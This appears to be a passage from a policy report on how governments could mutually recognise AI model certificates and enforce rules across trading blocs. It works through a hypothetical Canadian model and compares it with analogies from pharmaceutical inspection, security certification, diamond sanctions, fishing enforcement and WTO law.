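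The FDA judged inspectorates one at a time, so it could begin using the good ones without waiting for the rest. The American agency could do the same with laboratories that test AI models, starting with one in Canada. Its job would be harder than the FDA's, because these laboratories are still working out what to measure. Drug inspectors had decades of experience and broadly similar manufacturing standards, and the process still took five years from the first joint visits to the last approval.

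### Why security certifiers accept less than before

Common Criteria is a shared standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems. The manufacturer describes what the product should protect and against whom. A licensed laboratory evaluates it, and a national certification body issues the certificate. Evaluation levels run from 1 to 7. At higher levels, the laboratory examines the design and the manufacturer's tests more thoroughly, but the product is not necessarily more secure.

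More than 30 countries accept these certificates under a joint arrangement, though many of them issue none. Canada, Germany and the United States issue them. Members used to accept one another's certificates automatically up to level 4. In 2014 they agreed to cut this to level 2, except for products that a laboratory tested against a jointly written profile. A profile lists the threats to one type of product and the tests every laboratory must run.

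The members had found certificates at the higher levels hard to compare, because they depended more on each evaluator's judgement. Manufacturers could also choose which features to have evaluated, so two firewalls with level 4 certificates might have passed quite different evaluations. And evaluations were so slow that a newer version of the product was often on sale before the certificate appeared.

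Tern's refusal rate would suit a joint profile. Canada, Germany and the United States could agree on the requests, tools, standing instructions and scoring program, so that their laboratories got nearly the same number. A search for backdoors would be a poor fit, because it depends on the searcher's skill and on methods that soon go out of date. Members of an AI arrangement should probably start with a short list of repeatable tests and add to it, since withdrawing recognition later is awkward for everyone who relied on it.

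The Common Criteria arrangement also checks its issuers. Before a country may issue certificates, experts from other members observe it carrying out an evaluation, and they are supposed to return at least every five years. Any member can refuse a certificate on national security grounds.

### How recognition ends

Swiss makers of medical devices lost their easy access to the EU although nobody had found fault with their products. Under an agreement in force since 2002, the EU accepted certificates from Switzerland's approved body, and Swiss manufacturers needed no representative in the EU. The two sides had to update the agreement to match new EU rules on medical devices, which took effect on 26 May 2021. The EU refused to do so without progress on a much wider treaty about how its law would apply in relations with Switzerland. The Swiss government broke off talks on that treaty the day the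 new rules took effect, after disputes over wage protection and the rights of EU citizens.

Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint representatives in the EU, change their labels, and get any certificates they needed from a body inside the EU. Their trade association put the cost at 114 million Swiss francs initially and 75 million a year after that. Switzerland kept accepting European certificates because its hospitals needed the devices. A package that negotiators completed in December 2024 would restore the old access if both sides ratify it.

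An AI agreement could lapse the same way, and sooner, because governments often rewrite AI rules. The parties should agree in advance that a change in one side's rules does not automatically end recognition, and that existing certificates stay valid until they expire unless someone has evidence against them. This would give the Canadian firm time to find a European assessor, though it would not prevent a political quarrel.

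Regulators can also lose trust in each other for good reason. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency approved Boeing's 737 MAX largely because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified it. The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing employees. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

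The European agency grounded the MAX a day before the FAA did. It then insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself, carried out its own review of the flight controls, and sent its own pilots to fly the aircraft. It let the MAX return to service in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. The aviation agreement between the EU and the United States stayed in force throughout, but European officials relied on it less.

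They could do so because they had kept engineers and test pilots who were able to check an airliner. A government that relied entirely on Canada's certificates would have nobody to send when one turned out to be wrong. The MAX had also passed two approvals that depended heavily on the manufacturer. Tern's certificate could have the same weakness if a German official relied on a Canadian official, who relied on an auditor, who relied on the firm's logs. The certificate should therefore state who directly checked each claim.

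### What countries have signed for AI

Under the EU AI Act, a body outside the EU may do the work of a notified body, an organisation approved to check products against EU law. The European Commission's *Article 39* sets two conditions. The body's country must have an agreement with the EU, and the body must meet the requirements for European notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The provision has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39*. Under the European Commission's *Recital 127*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the Commission should actively pursue such agreements. Germany can't make its own agreement, because the Act requires one with the EU.

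There is little for foreign assessors to do yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. It also lets notified bodies approved under some of those product laws assess AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends about six months before the requirements for AI in such products begin.

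The Act also leaves few assessments to outside bodies. Among the listed sensitive uses, the European Union's scheme for approving assessors currently covers only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces. Where the Commission's AI Office supervises a system that needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for that assessment.

Even a complete agreement under Article 39 would not require anyone to accept Canada's account of Tern's origins. The Act's assessments check whether an AI system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy and cybersecurity, but they do not certify which base model the developer started from. Writing software also does not by itself make a model high-risk.

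Canada has made more progress with the EU than the United States has, though mostly in agreements rather than in practice. CETA, the trade agreement that the EU and Canada have applied provisionally since 2017, has a conformity assessment protocol under which each side accepts certificates from the other's approved bodies for listed products such as toys and machinery. In December 2025 the two sides signed a memorandum on AI, according to *EU–Canada Digital Partnership Council*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). But the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025) only expresses an intention to "launch exploratory talks towards the potential future mutual recognition" of assessments for AI and cybersecurity products. It mentions the CETA protocol as one possible route, and is more specific about cybersecurity,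 where it promises workshops on each side's laws, procedures and accreditation.

Global Affairs Canada (2026) reports that in March a joint committee highlighted opportunities for closer cooperation under the protocol, and its *Agenda* (2026) for a May meeting of regulators lists the protocol as a new work item. In a statement from a summit on 30 October, leaders said they aimed to "bring our standards closer through CETA" (European Council, *Canada and the European Union Building Together an Alliance for the Future*, 2026). Canada and the EU also finished negotiating a digital trade agreement that day, but lawyers and translators still have to work on the text before the two sides can sign it (European Commission, *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement*, 2026). The agreement promotes electronic signatures, which might help a German office accept the form of a Canadian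 certificate, though not its contents.

In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the United States and the EU say they "will commit to negotiate" a cybersecurity agreement. Read literally, this does not yet commit them to negotiate. The statement also reaffirms a working arrangement under the 1998 agreement, which allows American bodies to become notified bodies for radio equipment and assess all the essential requirements of the EU's radio equipment law, including cybersecurity.

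Nine months later, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) saw an "urgent need to start working" on the new agreement. Its June plan, *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026), would begin with a trial based on the radio equipment rules. The two sides would accept test results for agreed requirements in clearly defined groups of products, then extend the agreement where they could show that their rules were equivalent. DIGITALEUROPE's members would save money on testing, but the plan also makes sense for governments because it starts with results that two laboratories can compare. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and BusinessEurope's *Joint Statement* (2026) still called for mutual recognition of standards "whenever possible" and welcomed a new US–EU technology dialogue as a place to discuss AI governance and digital standards.

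Joint testing has gone further, perhaps because it doesn't require any country to accept another's results. The EU's AI Office and Singapore's AI Safety Institute have signed an arrangement that includes joint tests and shared benchmarks (EU Reporter, *EU and Singapore strengthen co-operation on AI safety*). The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. In 2024, members of an international network of AI safety institutes tested the same Meta Llama model and found that small differences in method affected the results. Laboratories have to find such differences before their governments can sensibly agree to accept each other's scores.

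### The weakest issuer

If several countries accept one another's certificates, a dishonest developer has to deceive only one of them. Suppose there are seven issuers. Six of them wrongly pass 2 per cent of bad applicants, and the seventh passes 20 per cent. If bad applicants spread themselves evenly, the share that gets a certificate is:

(6 × 2% + 20%) ÷ 7 ≈ 4.6%

If all the applicants go to the seventh issuer, 20 per cent get a certificate. The other six countries then accept the certificates it issued by mistake, however careful their own laboratories are.

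Developers might also try again after a refusal. If a bad applicant goes to all seven issuers in turn, and their mistakes are unrelated, its chance of getting at least one certificate is:

1 − 0.98⁶ × 0.8 ≈ 29%

In practice, retrying would help somewhat less than this because the issuers' mistakes would be partly related. A clumsy fraud tends to fail everywhere, and a clever one may pass everywhere. The table shows what two safeguards would do in the same example. With a shared refusal list, every issuer can see whom the others have turned down, so a refused developer cannot simply try elsewhere.

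| Safeguards | What bad applicants do | Share that gets a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| None | try every issuer | 29% |
| Refusal list only | apply once, to the weakest issuer | 20% |
| Suspension of the weakest issuer only | try the other six | 11% |
| Both | apply once, to any of the other six | 2% |

Assigning issuers at random, as a common fund might assign auditors, would reduce the share to 4.6 per cent if nobody could apply twice. It would also work before anyone knew which issuer was weak.

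Peer audits let the other issuers identify the weakest one so that they can suspend it. These audits are unusually easy with AI models, because a joint team could prepare 20 models with false histories and send identical copies to all seven issuers as if they came from ordinary developers. An issuer that wrongly passes 2 per cent of bad applicants would have less than a 1 per cent chance of passing three or more of the 20. The weakest issuer, which passes 20 per cent, would have about a 79 per cent chance, so two rounds would very probably expose it. Most of the work would be inventing convincing companies and training records to go with the models. Five years between audits, as under Common Criteria, would be far too long.

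A refusal list has to identify a model by more than its hash, which a refused developer could easily change. Issuers should record the company, its owners, the declared base model and a fingerprint of the weights. They should also record the reason for each refusal, because a developer refused over a missing invoice should be able to supply it and reapply, preferably to the same issuer, but a developer that invented its logs should not be able to reapply. Firms need a right to a quick appeal, since a mistaken entry would shut them out of seven countries at once.

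Suspension works fastest but causes the most diplomatic trouble. Under a consensus rule like the Kimberley Process's, the country that runs the weak issuer could veto the suspension. The members should agree on a trigger beforehand, such as an issuer wrongly passing three planted models, and let a majority suspend the issuer for new certificates while others recheck its old ones. Suspending one issuer leaves the rest of the arrangement working, whereas the Swiss medical-device industry lost its access all at once. Every certificate should name its issuer so buyers can tell which ones need rechecking.

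### What Tern's buyers could accept from Canada

Recognition of a certificate can be partial. The German buyers and the American agency could accept some of Canada's findings about Tern, recheck others, and make a few decisions themselves.

| Claim | German buyers | US agency |
|---|---|---|
| The file is the one Canada examined | compute the hash and check the signature themselves | the same |
| Tern descends from the stated Chinese base | accept the result, since any laboratory with both files can repeat it | accept it, with a repeat for sensitive uses |
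| The Norwegian training used 100 units of compute | accept it if the auditor saw the bills and logs | the same |
| Tern repairs software and refuses break-in requests at stated rates | accept scores from an agreed test, but apply their own pass mark | accept the scores, then make monthly spot checks |
| Its political slant is within stated limits | accept the English results and have a German laboratory run the German test | accept the English results |
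| A laboratory found no backdoor | treat it as a list of methods tried | the same, and limit what Tern can reach |
| The firm had permission to use the American model's text | accept Canada's check of the contract | also ask the American developer |
| Tern is a Canadian model | ignore the label and apply the relevant rule to the facts | the same |

Most of this could happen without a treaty. A private German buyer can write a Canadian laboratory's results into its contract and claim compensation if they prove false. The American agency can count them among the records called for in the General Services Administration's clause. A treaty becomes necessary where the law allows only an approved body to carry out an assessment, which could be the case if a German customer built Tern into a medical device.

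## Enforcing the rules across trading blocs

Canada, Germany and the United States could agree on every line of Tern's certificate and still disagree about what to do when a model has no certificate or a false one. If only one of them acts, the seller can still offer the model in the other two. Governments have had the same difficulty with diamonds, fish and farm goods. In each case, whoever wrote the rule needed help from countries that had not asked for the rule.

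### Russian diamonds and the Antwerp plan

An early American ban on Russian diamonds did not cover stones polished elsewhere, so a stone mined in Siberia and cut in India could still be sold in New York. In December 2023 the G7's leaders agreed to close this gap. Direct imports from Russia became illegal on 1 January 2024. On 1 March the ban widened to Russian stones of one carat or more that had been polished in another country, and in September the EU lowered the threshold to half a carat. The European Commission's *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2025) estimates that diamonds had earned Russia about €4 billion a year, including about €1.5 billion from the EU.

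The threshold applies to a stone's weight when it enters the EU. Cutting often removes about half the weight, so a rough Russian stone of just under a carat can arrive legally as a polished stone of just under half a carat.

To enforce the ban on larger stones, Belgium proposed sending rough diamonds bound for the G7 through a government office in Antwerp. Officials there would inspect the stones, enter them in a registry and issue a certificate with a 35-digit number, and a tracing system would follow each stone through polishing to the shop. This would have changed little for the EU, because Belgium already handled 99.99 per cent of its rough imports, but it would have meant a long detour for many others. IPIS pointed out that many African diamonds normally reached the market through Dubai.

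The presidents of Angola, Botswana and Namibia, whose countries mine about 30 per cent of the world's diamonds, complained to the G7 in February 2024. "They want to arrest this value and keep it in Antwerp," said Botswana's president, Mokgweetsi Masisi, according to Mmegi. De Beers wanted producing countries to certify stones at the mine, rightly arguing that Russian stones have more chances to slip in later in the supply chain. But this would mean relying on exporting governments, as the Kimberley Process does. Indian polishers and American jewellers objected to the cost and paperwork. Supporters of the plan suspected some of these businesses simply disliked scrutiny.

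The United States then lost interest. Reuters' *US lukewarm on G7 Russian diamond ban after industry backlash* (2024) quotes an informant who said American officials in the G7's working groups were "there but not engaging". A senior official said Washington still supported the ban but had never promised to have tracing in place by September. American buyers account for half of the G7's diamond jewellery market, so tracing could not work well without them.

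The G7 offered the producers a concession in November 2024. Botswana would become a second certification point, which its government and the G7 hoped to open in 2025, according to the UK government's *Joint statement on G7 diamond sanctions*. This would probably save the scheme, according to Reuters' *Botswana to become certifier in G7 Russian diamond ban* (2024). But the EU postponed compulsory tracing to March 2025 and then to January 2026. Rapaport's *EU Delays Traceability Rules, Requires Specific Mining Origin on Certs* quotes the EU's governments on the need to monitor "the level playing field among G7 partners".

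The EU eventually settled for much less with polished stones. In December 2025 the Commission blamed "a lack of coherence" in the evidence different countries required. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (Council of the European Union, 2026) now requires importers to declare that their polished diamonds were not mined, processed or produced in Russia. Importers sign the declaration themselves and keep the supporting papers in case an official asks for them. A ban on jewellery made in other countries with Russian stones still has no start date.

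Rough diamonds face stricter checks. Since March 2025, a Kimberley certificate for a parcel of mixed origin must list every country where the stones were mined. The United States also asks for the country of mining, according to National Jeweler's *EU Once Again Pushes Back Deadline on Diamond Traceability* (2025).

Both the EU and the United States exempt diamonds that left Russia before the ban. IDEX Online's *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027* reports that the American exemption now runs until September 2027. A dealer can support a claim for exemption with old customs papers. A similar exemption for AI models would be almost impossible to police, because a copy of Qwen downloaded before a ban is identical to one downloaded afterwards.

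Russia's deputy finance minister, Alexei Moiseev, said in November 2026 that he could not imagine how anyone would check every diamond. Kommersant's *Минфин ожидает подорожания бриллиантов в странах G7* (2026) also reports that he expects diamonds to cost more in the G7 than elsewhere and the trade to keep moving towards India and China. Moiseev has an obvious interest in calling the G7's ban on Russian diamonds futile. But if G7 buyers do pay more because Russian stones are scarce there, the ban must be keeping some out.

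### Yellow and red cards for fishing nations

The EU has had more success with illegal fishing. Since 2010, almost all wild-caught sea fish entering the EU has needed a catch certificate from the country whose flag the boat flies. As with Kimberley certificates, a careless government can undermine the system by approving anything its exporters bring in, so the Commission assesses the governments that issue the certificates as well as the fish.

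If a country tolerates illegal fishing, the Commission issues a formal warning, known as a yellow card, and begins talks about what has to change. Trade continues during the talks. A country that does not improve can get a red card, after which the EU bans its catch. The Commission withdraws either card once the country fixes the problems.

By early 2023 the Commission had opened 27 of these procedures, and seven had led to a red card, according to EUbusiness. Sri Lanka, a large supplier of tuna and swordfish, lost access to the EU market in early 2015 and regained it in 2016 after tightening its controls. The Commission gave Thailand a yellow card in 2015 and lifted it in January 2019, citing progress, according to *EU lifts Thailand's 'yellow card' for illegal fishing* (EUbusiness, 2019).

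The European Court of Auditors' *EU action to combat illegal fishing* (2022) found that the cards had led to reform in most of the countries concerned. The EU IUU Fishing Coalition's *EU scheme to tackle illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing brings positive results* (2022) says they also reduced illegal fishing. The coalition consists of campaign groups that support the scheme, and illegal catches are hard to count, so the evidence that the cards led to reform is stronger than the evidence that they reduced illegal fishing.

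The EU has this influence because it buys 34 per cent of the world's fish imports by value, and few exporters can replace it quickly. But a threat to stop buying means little to countries that sell the EU hardly any fish, and Agence Europe's *EU Court of Auditors calls on EU countries to do more* reports the auditors regretted that the cards often went to such countries.

Politics may also protect important partners. When the Commission withdrew South Korea's yellow card in 2015, Green members of the European Parliament said that trade policy had prevailed over continuing concerns (Greens/EFA's *Illegal fishing*). The Greens were in opposition and offered no proof of a bargain, but people will always suspect one when the same body judges a country and wants its trade.

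A warning can also last for years. Vietnam has had a yellow card since 2017. In October 2026 its deputy prime minister called removing the card a particularly important political task, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam targets EC's IUU fishing 'yellow card' removal as top political priority* (2026), and the country was preparing for its sixth EU inspection (Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Lutte contre la pêche INN* (2026)). On 4 December its environment ministry was still urging coastal provinces to fix the faults the Commission had found. The card has kept Vietnam's government working on the problem for nine years without a ban, but throughout that time the EU has continued to buy fish from a country whose controls it considers inadequate.

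The EU's own checks are uneven. The country of destination inspects the paperwork, and the fish can then go on sale anywhere in the EU, so importers have a reason to pick the country with the laxest officials. The auditors call this "control shopping". Since January 2026, importers and officials have had to use a shared digital system for catch certificates. That should make it much harder to use the same certificate in two countries, which is like showing two auditors the same data-centre bills.

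### The deforestation law

In 2023 the EU passed a law against importing products from recently cleared forest. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood, and many goods made from them. The importer must show that nobody cleared the land after 31 December 2020, and must give the coordinates of every plot the product came from. Officials can compare the coordinates with satellite pictures, so they have evidence that doesn't depend on the exporter or its government.

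The Commission also sorts countries into three risk classes. Each year, EU members must check 1 per cent of the companies that buy from low-risk countries, 3 per cent for standard risk and 9 per cent for high risk. In May 2025 the Commission put only Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia in the high-risk class. It rated Brazil and Indonesia, which have lost very large areas of forest, as standard risk.

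The law was supposed to apply from the end of 2024. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and many other exporters objected that Europeans were imposing their own standards on poorer countries and that smallholders could not supply the data. The United States also asked for a delay in 2024. That October the Commission proposed postponing the law by a year, citing trading partners' concerns among its reasons.

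In 2025 the Commission asked for another delay, this time because it feared its computer system could not handle the number of declarations. A month earlier, in a joint trade statement with Washington, it had promised to address the concerns of American producers and accepted that their goods posed a negligible risk to the world's forests. In December 2025 the EU postponed the rules to 30 December 2026 for larger companies and 30 June 2027 for the smallest, and simplified the paperwork.

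Besides trading partners, European foresters, farmers and several EU governments lobbied against the law. Some large food companies, including Nestlé and Ferrero, opposed the second delay because they had already paid to comply. Repeated postponement puts the firms that prepared first at a disadvantage, and they may prepare less carefully next time.

### What made the difference

| | Russian diamonds | Illegal fishing | Deforestation |
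|---|---|---|---|
| Buying power | large, but the biggest buyer would not join in tracing | 34 per cent of world fish imports | large for cocoa and coffee, smaller for soya |
| Steps before a full ban | none for the country; phased by size of stone | warning, talks, then a ban | more checks for riskier countries |
| Entry point | one city, until producers objected | any EU port, with uneven checks | any EU port, with one shared computer system |
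| Special treatment | stones that left Russia before the ban | alleged leniency towards South Korea | lighter checks for low-risk countries |
| Result | import ban in force, tracing of polished stones much weakened | reforms in most countries with cards | two delays |

Buying power helps only if the members use it together. The EU could run the fishing scheme alone, but it needed the United States' help to trace diamonds. An AI scheme would be closer to the diamond ban, because American companies are among the largest users of Chinese open-weight models.

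The warning stage probably explains much of the fishing scheme's success, though nobody has tested its effect separately. The EU loses nothing by issuing a yellow card, reformers in the warned country can cite it, and the EU can warn one government at a time. The deforestation law instead made demands on all exporters at once, which gave them a shared reason to oppose it.

A single entry point makes inspection easier, but others will want the business it brings to its host. Allies who need a laboratory for checking models should therefore open several from the start, with the same tests and a shared register. Exempting friendly countries reduces opposition, but each exemption also creates a way to evade the rules. Tern would be an example if the EU copied its refined-oil rule for AI models. In April 2026 the EU added Liechtenstein, which has no significant refineries, to that rule's list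 of exempt countries, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

### Where a government can stop a model

Because an AI model arrives as a download, customs officers can't hold it at a port as they can diamonds, fish or cocoa. A government instead has to act against someone who publishes, runs, buys or sells the model.

| Where | What a government can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public procurement | refuse to buy the model | private use |
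| Download platforms | order a platform to remove or block the file | existing copies, and platforms abroad |
| Cloud hosting | forbid hosts to run it for customers | companies' own servers |
| Payment | ban payments to the developer | free downloads |
| Liability | make the seller pay for harm | sellers with no assets in reach |

Public procurement is the easiest place to start, because a government needs power only over its own officials. The American GSA clause and the order against DeepSeek both work this way.

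Large platforms and hosts usually obey the laws of the countries where they do business. A host can also compute a model's hash and check it against a list. But a Chinese developer can publish the same file on ModelScope, Alibaba's platform, where a German order would have little effect.

In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent Germans' personal data to China. She asked them to consider blocking it. Her complaint concerned only the app, so it did not affect German companies that ran DeepSeek's weights on their own computers.

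Liability works even when officials know nothing about the model, since the injured person brings the case. A new EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. If a company builds a free open-weight model into something it sells, the company is responsible for defects in the model, not the volunteer who published it. But the directive compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a German business that lost money because Tern wrote faulty code would have to rely on its contract.

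### Why nobody can recall the weights

A developer can't recall a model's weights the way a carmaker recalls a car, because copies of the weights have no serial number or registered owner. A copy can run without an internet connection, so the developer can't switch it off, and whoever has it can copy it to a memory card or another server without telling anyone.

In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people had already downloaded the files and went on sharing them.

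Suppose 10,000 people download a model before a government bans it, and 99.9 per cent of them delete it. Ten people still have copies, and any one of them could redistribute the model worldwide. Blocking the file by its hash would stop only exact copies. Checking a fingerprint of the weights would also catch some altered copies, but only where somebody runs the test.

A ban can still change what law-abiding companies do. Airbnb, for example, can't easily hide a model it uses every day to answer customers. A ban would do far less to stop a criminal who wants a model without safeguards.

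### Powers in Brussels and Washington

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If a provider breaks the rules, or the tests reveal a serious risk across the EU, the Commission can require changes or make the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider of open weights could stop offering new downloads, but it has no way to recall copies already downloaded.

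The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, so a small developer could owe more than it earns in a year. The fine would be harder to collect from a company with no offices, customers or bank accounts in the EU.

None of these duties depends on a model's nationality. The Commission could act against an American or Chinese provider that withheld required documents, but it could not fine either for its nationality. Publishers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

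The United States has broader powers. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. The State Department has also been raising the issue with other governments. But AsiaOne reported that, as of 20 November, Washington had not punished any Chinese developer for distillation.

The American government could act against a foreign developer in two main ways. The Commerce Department could put the developer on its Entity List, which would require suppliers to get a licence before sending it American technology such as chips. The department had already listed Zhipu in January 2025, for other reasons. The Treasury could freeze the developer's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. The Treasury's measures would hurt a company that sells access to its models, but Americans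 who use free weights don't pay the developer, so there would be no payments to block.

It is unclear whether such a freeze would make it illegal to use the weights. The government might argue that anyone who accepts the developer's licence is dealing in the developer's property. A user might reply that Congress exempted "informational materials" from the main sanctions law, an argument that helped TikTok win in court in 2020. Officials would also have to prove the distillation, and the best evidence would probably be the usage records of the American developer, which would be accusing a competitor.

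### Certifying whole countries

In 2023 Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and his co-authors proposed judging countries instead of AI models. An international organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. National regulators would license and inspect the developers. The proposal was based on civil aviation, where a UN agency audits how governments oversee their airlines and lets those governments inspect the aircraft.

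Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to join. Members would refuse goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and would stop exporting advanced chips and other specialised inputs to those countries. Countries outside the arrangement would find it harder to build AI and to sell products made with it.

The plan makes auditing easier, because there are only a few dozen national regulators to audit rather than thousands of companies, and it lets developers show their secrets only to their own government. The plan also resembles the fishing cards, which have worked reasonably well, but several problems are worse for AI than for fishing.

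Importers would have to find out whether AI from an uncertified country had helped make a product. A shirt may involve one model that forecast demand, another that designed the pattern and a third that answered the factory's email. This would be harder to trace than the metal in a phone, which is still there when the phone is sold, and most companies that trace four metals still can't say where they came from. The chip controls look more practical, because chips are physical and only a few companies make the best ones.

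Judging a country as a whole also treats its careful and careless developers alike. If China failed, a university in Shanghai with excellent records would lose its market. A careless Canadian firm would gain a reputation it had not earned if Canada passed. When buyers boycotted Congolese minerals, they avoided an entire region and hurt people who had done nothing wrong.

China's size is the hardest problem. The EU could do without fish from most of the countries it warned, but by 2025 it had never given a card to China, which has the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet. Refusing all goods made with Chinese AI could eventually mean refusing most Chinese goods. China would retaliate, and members would soon ask for exemptions. If members certified China to avoid this, they would have to trust its regulators' reports about its developers.

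Trager and his co-authors limited their plan to civilian AI because states are unlikely to let outsiders inspect military systems. This limit makes agreement more likely but leaves a gap, since a bank and an army can use the same base model.

### What trade law would allow

World Trade Organization rules forbid members from treating a product worse because of which member it comes from, or favouring domestic products over similar imports. A separate agreement on technical barriers applies these principles to product standards, which must not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate purpose. It also encourages members to recognise one another's tests.

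An old trade dispute over shrimp resembles what governments are now considering for AI. The United States once banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but not the method. American officials had demanded nearly the same rules as their own, had negotiated seriously with only some of the countries, and had turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if it came from an uncertified country. The United States then agreed to accept programmes that were comparably effective, and won the follow-up case in 2001. An AI scheme that certified whole countries would be more likely to survive a similar challenge if it also admitted well-documented models from uncertified countries.

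The second dispute concerned an American law that required shops to label beef and pork with where the animals had been born, raised and slaughtered. Meatpackers found it cheapest to buy only American animals, which saved them from keeping different herds apart. Canada and Mexico complained, and the WTO ruled that the record-keeping burden was out of proportion to what shoppers learned. In 2015 it authorised more than $1 billion a year in retaliatory tariffs, and Congress repealed the rule for both meats. The proposed disclosure of Chinese models might likewise lead companies to avoid those models, as its supporters hope.

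However, these rules on goods may not apply to AI models. A model on a disk is a good, but WTO members have argued since the 1990s, without settling the question, about whether the same file is a good or a service when downloaded. Access to a model on a foreign server is almost certainly a service, and the agreement on technical barriers does not cover services.

The services agreement is looser. A member must generally treat all foreign suppliers alike, but it has to open its market and treat them like domestic companies only in the sectors it has listed. The United States and the EU listed computer services in the 1990s, but lawyers could dispute whether a chatbot that gives medical advice is a computer service or a medical one. A country that recognises Canada's certificates must also give other members an adequate opportunity to show that theirs should be recognised too.

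Government purchases fall outside most of these rules. A separate procurement agreement covers them for the members that signed it, including the United States, Canada and the EU. China is not a party, so it can't use the agreement to challenge a ban on Chinese models in federal contracts. Canada could complain if an American agency invented a special nationality test to reject Tern, because the agreement requires parties to use their normal rules of origin for purchases it covers.

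A government can also invoke national security. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that it could review such claims, but the United States insists that each country decides for itself. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so a losing government can stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing. For now, fear of retaliation probably restrains governments more than fear of losing a case.

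### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026, the US government gave allies a reason to doubt that American origin is the safe option. The discussion so far has treated it that way, as American procurement officials naturally do.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. Rasser (2026) says in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the two models were offline worldwide for 18 days. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

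Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury secretary. Anthropic said the Commerce Department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to Rasser, the public never learned whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's finding. Some people suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had already quarrelled with Anthropic over how the military could use its models. Rasser's argument does not depend on the motive, because he thinks even a sound concern needed a proper process.

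The legal basis was also doubtful. The government relied on export control law, which restricts sending sensitive technology abroad or sharing it with foreigners. But when someone in Germany types a question to a model in Virginia, the model stays in Virginia and only the answer goes abroad. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

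For allies, the affair shows that "American" on a certificate can describe either a model's origin or who controls its operation. The models' ancestry and weights were the same on 13 June as on 11 June. The failure was in operational control, because a government that German customers did not elect could end their service over a weekend. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American developers that their main products can be suspended with little notice. Their foreign customers face the same risk and have less influence in Washington.

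The order would not have affected a German company running downloaded Qwen weights. Beijing can't recall those weights either, which protects users from losing the model but hinders governments that want to remove it. That does not make Qwen the safer choice, since it may have inherited faults that Fable 5 lacks. But a hospital that depends on a model should know who can switch it off and keep a tested replacement on its own servers.

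Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of advanced models, with proportionate emergency powers and a path towards mutual recognition with allies. Such an agency would make sudden shutdowns less likely. Germany would still depend on an American decision, so it should ask for advance notice, a written reason and time to move essential services, except where the danger is immediate. Tern's certificate should name the company and the country that can end the service.

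### A failed check in Germany

Suppose that in 2027 the Canadian firm releases Tern 2, with a certificate that names the same Chinese base model as before. A German laboratory picks it for a repeat check. Tern 2's weights barely resemble the stated base but closely match another Chinese model, and a rerun of the first training segment also fails. The firm's engineers had switched to a newer base, and the Canadian auditor had reused the ancestry result from the first Tern.

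The laboratory tells the Canadian issuer, which gives the firm ten days to explain. The firm admits the change and says a manager forgot to update the form. The issuer then withdraws the certificate, publishes the reason and rechecks the auditor's other work. Canada should not lose its recognition over one mistake, but a series of mistakes should lead to a warning, as in the fishing scheme.

The AI Act offers little help in Germany. Like the first Tern, Tern 2 involved too little further training to make the Canadian firm a provider under the Commission's guidelines, so the Commission has no obvious ground to fine it. The German buyers can cancel their contracts or claim compensation, and competitors can sue over misleading advertising. Public authorities in the EU can exclude a company from public contracts for serious misrepresentation, normally for up to three years, unless it shows that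 it has put things right.

The American agency sees the withdrawal when its software next checks the list. If the new base came from DeepSeek, the removal order applies and the agency has to delete Tern 2 or seek an exception, however well the model works. No such order exists for Alibaba, so the agency can keep a model built on an Alibaba base while it reviews the firm's records under the GSA clause.

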